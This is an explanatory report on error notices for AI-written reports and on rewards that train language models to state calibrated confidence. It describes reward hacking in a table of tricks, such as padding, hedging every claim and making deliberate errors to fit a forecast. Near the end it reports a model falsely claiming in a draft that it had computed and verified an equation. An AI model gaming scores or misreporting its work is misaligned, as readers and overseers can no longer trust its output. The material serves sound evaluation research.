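> This report makes about 300 checkable claims. We expect about six to be wrong, and probably between three and ten. We have marked the 20 we are least sure of with a note such as "(85% sure)". About three of those 20 are probably wrong. About three of the 280 unmarked claims are probably wrong too, and we don't know which. Six errors would not change our finding that most of the companies raised their fares, but a single error could change the fleet total of 31 ships, so we suggest checking that total before you use it.

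Readers need the total of 300 claims because six errors in 300 is a good record for most purposes, while six in 20 would be terrible. The range from three to ten shows that six is a forecast, and it lets an outside checker test whether the publisher's ranges are reliable. The range depends on errors being independent, so a publisher that relied heavily on one doubtful source should also name that source in the notice.

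The marks show readers where to start checking. Someone who checks the 20 marked claims will find an error in about one of every seven, compared with one in 82 of the unmarked claims. The notice includes the sentence "Most of those are right" because the results on hedging suggest that people may otherwise reject marked claims that are true. The publisher should leave that sentence out if specialists find that fewer than half of the marked claims in earlier reports were true, but in that case it should probably have deleted those claims rather than marked them.

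The sentence about unmarked claims addresses the implied truth effect. Without it, readers could reasonably conclude that the publisher had found and marked all six errors. The sentence also has to say that the publisher doesn't know which three unmarked claims are wrong, because the publisher would otherwise correct them.

The last two sentences connect the errors to what readers will use. Most people who read about ferry fares want to know whether fares went up, and few will check a founding date. The fares finding is based on enough companies to hold despite all six errors, but an error in any one of three figures could make the fleet total wrong. The publisher should repeat each of these sentences beside the conclusion it concerns, since a reader who arrives at chapter four from a search engine may never see the first page.

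For the same reason, each mark should make sense by itself. In the body of the report, a marked claim might read, "The company runs nine ships (85% sure)", with a link to the passage it came from. Wintle's results support putting the number in the sentence. Plain text also stays with the claim when someone copies it into an email or another report, while a coloured background often disappears. If the publisher knows only that these claims are weaker than the rest, and hasn't tested whether 85% is accurate, it should write "less certain" instead of a number.

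### A vague notice and an overmarked report

Many publishers would prefer something like this:

> This report was prepared with the help of AI and may contain errors. Please verify important information.

Like any standing disclaimer, the notice would be just as true of a report with 60 errors. A reader who took its advice seriously would have to decide which of 300 claims were important and then check them without knowing where to begin. Clayton's results suggest that other readers would become slightly more doubtful about all claims, including true ones. After seeing the same sentence on ten reports, most readers would probably stop reading it.

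A cautious publisher can make the opposite mistake and mark every claim below 99% confidence. In the ferry report, that would mean 100 marks instead of 20:

| | 20 marks | 100 marks |
|---|---|---|
| Expected errors among marked claims | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| Marked claims to check for each error found | about 7 | about 19 |
| Chance that the first ten marked claims checked are all true | 20% | 57% |
| Expected errors among unmarked claims | 3.4 | 1.0 |

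The extra marks cover more errors, which would help a reader who has time to check 100 claims or who needs every claim to be right. But most readers will check at most a few. With 100 marks, more than half of those who check ten will find nothing wrong, and they may decide that the marks mean nothing. A forty-page report would also have two or three marks on every page instead of one on every other page. In Bo's experiment, highlighting uncertain words lowered people's ratings of how accurate and helpful the advice was, without significantly improving their use of it.

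Making the extra marks fainter, with one shade for 97% and another for 85%, wouldn't solve this. Bo and colleagues used two shades and reminded people on every page what they meant. A publisher with more doubtful claims than readers can reasonably check should instead verify some of them before publication, or make them vaguer or delete them.

A publisher can test with its own readers how many marks they will tolerate and whether they understand the sentence about unmarked claims. It could plant a few known errors in a test copy, some marked and some not, and give one group the notice and another group none. Both groups would then use the report for a real task, such as writing a one-page briefing, and be told about the planted errors afterwards. The publisher should count how many planted errors reach the briefings, and how many true claims readers leave out because they no longer trust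 them. With 100 people in each group, it could be fairly sure of detecting an increase from 30% to 50% in the share of readers who catch a given error. It would probably miss an increase from 30% to 35%, but an improvement that small would hardly justify changing the notice.

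## Training and scoring models on the warnings they give

A publisher can write a useful notice only if the model that wrote the report shows which of its claims are doubtful. Most models state sound and doubtful claims in the same confident tone, partly because developers have rewarded them for doing so. Developers can change the rewards, but a model can improve almost any score without giving better warnings, so the choice of score matters a great deal.

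### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace confident falsehoods to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to predict text. It can learn spelling, which follows patterns, but the birthday of a little-known person follows none. They expect the model at this stage to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once. The founding date of a small ferry company is the same sort of fact.

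Later training should remove these inventions, but developers choose models and methods by their test scores. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. A blind guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point and "I don't know" has none, so guessing raises the expected score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

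OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini wins by two points, although it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose putting a confidence target *t* in each question. The model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points. The penalty is 1 for a target of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 75% as 2.) Answering has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right is above *t*. Dr. Truthlove uses the same rule to decide what to believe. With a penalty of 1, gpt-5-thinking-mini's answers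 would score −4 per 100 questions and o4-mini's −51, while a model that always answered "I don't know" would score 0.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They added a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and declines to give a final answer if the two disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated a 50% target, it raised every model's score by 3 to 12 points. At targets of 75% and 90%, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than never answering.

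This shows that the new scoring would favour a safeguard, but not that models trained under it would guess less. Maginative's *AI Hallucinations Are a Test-Taking Problem, Says OpenAI* points out that every major benchmark would have to change its scoring. A developer could add penalties to its own training alone, but its models would then look worse on the old tests. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence target, so a model that holds back when given one might still guess in ordinary use.

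### From one answer to a whole report

The proposal needs changes to work for reports. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a long response could count as an error if it contains any falsehood, though they add that considering the number of falsehoods would be natural. Under the any-falsehood rule, the ferry report has a 0.2% chance of counting as correct. Even with a 50% target, its expected score is about −1, so the model should refuse to write it.

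Scoring each claim separately is more sensible. With a 90% target, a claim the model is 98% confident in has an expected score of 0.80, and one it is 85% confident in has an expected score of −0.50, so the model should keep the first and leave out the second.

But an exam has fixed questions, whereas the writer of a report chooses which claims to make and can gain points by adding easy ones. Omissions are also harder to interpret. A blank on an exam shows that the student didn't know the answer, but if the ferry report leaves out the fleet size, a reader can't tell whether the writer was unsure of it or thought it unimportant. The writer can also include the claim and mark it "(85% sure)", which a score based only on right, wrong and "I don't know" doesn't account for.

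### Rewards for honest confidence

To reward marks of this kind, a developer needs a *proper scoring rule*, which gives forecasters their best average score when they state the probability they actually believe. The Brier score, which measures squared error, is a proper scoring rule, but the bet that Xu and colleagues used in training is not. If an answer is 60% likely to be right, the expected Brier score is 0.24 for a stated confidence of 60% and 0.33 for one of 90%, where lower is better.

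Rewarding a good Brier score alone would be a mistake, because a model can get a perfect one by giving a wrong answer on purpose and stating 0% confidence. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a small Qwen model trained only on its Brier score ended up with almost perfect calibration and no right answers. When the same model was trained only for correctness, it got 63% right, but its confidence was 36 percentage points too high on average. Subtracting the Brier score from the reward for correctness kept accuracy at 63% and reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.04.

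*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains this combined reward, which Damani and colleagues introduced as RLCR. If *c* is the stated confidence, the model receives

1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer, and −c² for a wrong one.

A model that honestly states its chance *p* of being right has an expected reward of p², which is more than the 0 it would get for a deliberate mistake. This depends on the Brier score having a maximum penalty. *Log loss*, which is −ln of the probability given to what actually happened, is also a proper scoring rule but has no maximum. With log loss in the combined reward, an honest model that is 60% sure has an expected reward of 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07, so a deliberate mistake would earn a higher reward. Using log loss in the Qwen experiment cut accuracy to 20%.

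Xuan and colleagues found a smaller flaw in the Brier version. A right answer given with 0% confidence scores 0, the same as the best possible wrong answer. In their own version, every right answer scores at least 1 and every wrong answer scores at most 0.

### Training on what readers can forecast

These rewards are for single answers with one confidence each. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, extended the idea to paragraphs by scoring the forecasts that a reader makes after reading one. They trained Llama 2 7B in four steps:

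1. The model writes many paragraphs in response to the same request. A second model summarises them in one paragraph, with confidences based on how often each claim appears. If 90% of the drafts credit the song "No Distance Left to Run" to Alt-J and 5% to Blur, the summary gives those percentages.
2. The first model trains on these summaries, so that it learns to write such paragraphs directly.
3. It writes new paragraphs. For each one, a program standing in for a reader uses the paragraph to give probabilities for the possible answers to a related question.
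4. The model's reward is ln of the probability that this reader gave to the right answer. The song is by Blur, so the summary in step 1 would earn −3.0. A paragraph that gave Blur 50% would earn −0.7.

With human readers, the ECE of the forecasts was 0.16 after the second step and 0.12 after the fourth. The answers were at least as accurate as those of a model trained only for factuality. On biographies, which the training did not include, the ECE for single claims was much worse, at 0.27. Band and colleagues attribute some of the accuracy on biographies to vaguer claims, which are easier to get right.

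The model is old, but the method would suit notices well. A developer could ask the reader how many of a report's claims are false and reward the model according to how close the answer is to the true count. The hard part would be getting the true counts, because a developer would have to check many reports for errors, whereas the researchers took their correct answers from a set of trivia questions.

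### Training on claims with confidences

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, train a model to list its claims, with a confidence for each, before it writes the final text. Their method, CURE, has three stages:

1. The model learns the format from examples in which another model has corrected the confidences to match VeriScore's verdicts. Further training rewards claims that are relevant, checkable and consistent with the model's reasoning.
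2. Another model corrects the confidences in new outputs without changing the claims. The model in training learns to prefer the corrected versions.
3. The model learns to make more true claims. Each claim earns 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, minus a fixed charge of 0.6. This reward doesn't act on the words that express confidence, so it shouldn't undo the second stage.

The charge of 0.6 per claim discourages padding. A true claim earns 0.4 and a false one loses 0.6, so a claim is worth making only if it is more than 60% likely to be true, which is equivalent to setting a 60% confidence target. To make the model leave out the ferry report's 85% claims, a developer would have to raise the charge to about 0.9. At a charge of 1, even a true claim earns nothing, and the researchers found that the model became too cautious.

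For Llama 3.1 8B, training raised the share of supported claims from 74.5% to 90.2% on LongFact and from 45.7% to 65.9% on biographies. The confidences improved less. AUROC, which measures how well they rank true claims above false ones, rose from 0.59 to 0.67 on LongFact but fell from 0.69 to 0.68 on biographies. ECE on biographies also worsened, from 0.12 to 0.19. The model became much better at choosing claims, but a publisher still couldn't rely on its confidences to place marks.

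Liu and Wang also tried rewarding truth and calibration together. About 95% of the confidences then rose above 0.9, whether or not the claims were true. As the model improved, most of its claims were true, so it could score well by giving high confidence to all of them. The combined reward also added 1 − (confidence − outcome)² to each claim's score, so the model could have earned 1 − 0.6, or 0.4 points, for a false claim with 0% confidence, which gives the reader no information.

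### Exploring first and committing later

CURE can print its confidences beside the claims. The method in *Only Say What You Know*, called calibration-aware generation, keeps its judgments in the reasoning and uses them to decide what goes into the answer. The training works like this:

1. A model reasons about a question and answers it as usual.
2. VeriScore checks the claims in each step of the reasoning. A program labels the step reliable if a large enough share of them has support, and unreliable otherwise.
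3. GPT-5 rewrites the answer, removing or weakening anything that came from an unreliable step and adding nothing new.
4. The model trains on the labelled reasoning and the rewritten answer together, so that it learns to produce both in one go.

Some smaller models then received extra training guided by a stronger one. In a check of 1,000 rewritten answers, the share of supported claims had risen from 68% to 80%, and 96% of the answers added no new content.

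The table gives average scores for Llama-3.1-8B on five sets of prompts.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 61.51 |
| Declining to answer when unsure | 24.17 |
| Reinforcement learning for factuality, two versions | 67.95 and 68.10 |
| Calibration-aware generation | 71.79 |

Declining to answer scored so badly because it discards an answer's true claims along with the false ones. The scores are F₁ scores, which combine precision with the number of supported claims, so 71.79 doesn't mean that 72% of the claims were true. Some other models gained less, such as Qwen3-4B, which rose from 60.60 to 63.23, and to 66.10 with the extra training.

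The final answer doesn't show the labels, so readers get fewer errors but no warning about the ones that remain. A publisher could use the hidden labels to mark likely errors, after testing how often claims from steps labelled "unreliable" are false.

Both this method and CURE use VeriScore in training and testing. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to write claims that VeriScore accepts. On DeepFact's scientific claims, VeriScore was right only 52.5% of the time. People could check a random sample of claims from before and after training to measure how much of the improvement is real.

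### Scoring a notice

A developer that wants a model to write good notices has to score the notices themselves. A simple proper rule exists for ranges that should contain the error count 90% of the time:

score = width of the range + 20 × distance by which the count misses it.

A lower score is better. Extending either end of the range by one error adds 1 to the score, but takes off 20 if the count lies beyond that end. Extending an end therefore lowers the expected score only while there is more than a 5% chance of a count beyond it, so the best range leaves about a 5% chance on each side.

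Suppose one forecaster gives the ferry report a range of three to ten errors and another gives none to 17.

| | "Three to ten" | "None to 17" |
|---|---|---|
| The report has no errors | 67 | 17 |
| It has six | 7 | 17 |
| It has 14 | 87 | 17 |
| Average over many reports, if errors are independent | 10 | 17 |
| Average for the system that writes two kinds of report | 77 | 22 |

The narrow range is better if errors are independent but much worse if they cluster. A developer can't tell from a single report which forecaster is better, so they should compare averages over many reports.

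No single range can express a forecast such as "about five, or about 29 if the trade magazine is wrong", but a forecaster can give a probability to every possible count, and the developer can score those probabilities with log loss. If the ferry report has six errors, a forecast based on independent errors, which gave that count a 16% probability, has a loss of 1.8. A forecast based on the two kinds of report, which gave it 0.2%, has a loss of 6.1. If the report has no errors, the first forecast has a loss of 6.1 and the second 0.8.

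A good notice can accompany a bad report, so the developer also needs separate scores for the text:

- *Factual precision* is 98% for the ferry report.
- *Recall* shows whether the report covers what it should. Before seeing the report, someone writes 50 questions that it ought to answer, then counts how many it answers correctly.
- *Placing of marks* needs a cost for each kind of mistake. If an unmarked false claim costs 9 points and a marked true one costs 1, it pays to mark a claim when it is more than 10% likely to be false.

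The doubts about the ferry report's claims add up to 6.4 expected errors. With a penalty of 9 points for each unmarked error and 1 for each marked true claim, the expected penalty with no marks is 6.4 × 9, or about 58 points. Marking the 20 weakest claims lowers it to about 48, because 3.4 expected errors stay unmarked and about 17 true claims get a mark. Marking 100 claims raises it to about 104. Developers should raise the 9-point penalty for subjects where errors do more harm. Small changes to such rewards can matter. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), some early rewards for an uncertainty marker led the model to use it too often, and others produced no useful signal. The final version flagged many more errors without making the answers worse.

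### Ways to game the scores

A model in training will find whatever raises its score, including things that don't help readers.

| Trick | Score that it improves | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge every claim | Share of errors with a mark | Charge for marks on true claims. Marking all 300 would cost 294 points. |
| Give a huge range | Share of reports whose count falls inside | Charge for width. "None to 300" always scores 300. |
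| Pad the report with trivial claims | Precision and F₁ | Score recall on questions fixed in advance, and count errors per report. |
| Split claims finely | Precision | Use one outside program to split every report, and merge claims that overlap. |
| Leave out anything difficult | Precision | Score recall. |
| Always announce the average error rate | Calibration | Compare the forecast with one that never changes. |
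| Make errors to fit the forecast | Range score | Finish the report before forecasting, and reward its accuracy separately. |

Padding can raise a score even when a test doesn't count claims. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 from scores on HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to clinicians' questions, because longer answers have more chances to satisfy the grading criteria. A fixed penalty would be too crude for reports, since some subjects need forty pages, but the developer could compare reports of similar length.

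A model that always announces its average error rate is harder to catch, because the rate is correct. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) warns that a system trained to minimise ECE learns to be right on average without learning to tell cases apart. For the system that writes two kinds of report, a notice of "none to 17" every time averages 22 on the range score. A forecaster that could recognise the two kinds would write "none or one" for the good reports and "nine to 21" for the bad ones, and average about 7. The gap between the two scores measures how well the forecaster can tell reports apart, so a developer should publish the score of the unchanging forecast beside the model's own.

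The last trick in the table is possible when the same model writes the report and the forecast. If the model forecasts three to ten errors and then corrects all but two, its range score worsens from 7 to 27 because it improved the report. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* therefore recommends using its scores to train a separate confidence estimator while the main model stays fixed, rather than as the only reward for the main model. Proper scoring rules work well when a forecaster can't change the outcome. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), training on any of several such rules improved both the Brier score and the ECE on 965 new questions.

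### What developers publish about stated uncertainty

Developers publish little that would let a reader score a model's warnings. Results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, include a calibration error, which Kalai and colleagues report was above 70% for most models. They also explain why it is a poor measure of false statements. A model that always answered wrongly with 0% confidence would have no calibration error, while one that always answered correctly with 0% confidence would have an error of 100%.

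The GPT-5.6 card comes closer to what a reader needs because it forecasts behaviour in real conversations. Before release, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each, and used a model to label the misbehaviour. After comparing the results with a similar simulation of GPT-5.5, OpenAI expects the new model to show 10% less "concealed uncertainty" (presumably replies that hide doubts that appeared in its reasoning) and about 30% less misrepresentation of completed work.

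The 10% improvement is modest and uncertain. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5, the simulated rates typically differed from those in the model's real conversations by a factor of 1.5. Comparing two simulations should cancel some of that error, but probably not all of it. OpenAI also tested several kinds of misbehaviour without adjusting for the number of tests, which makes a chance result more likely.

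The card reports that, during internal use, Sol edited a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, when it had done neither. A reader would have trusted the equation more than if Sol hadn't mentioned checking it. OpenAI's forecast covers how often such things happen in chat, but doesn't estimate how often a claim is true when the model says it is sure, or how many errors to expect in a report. OpenAI also couldn't fairly compare its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 with what happened after release, because it had changed its method in the meantime.
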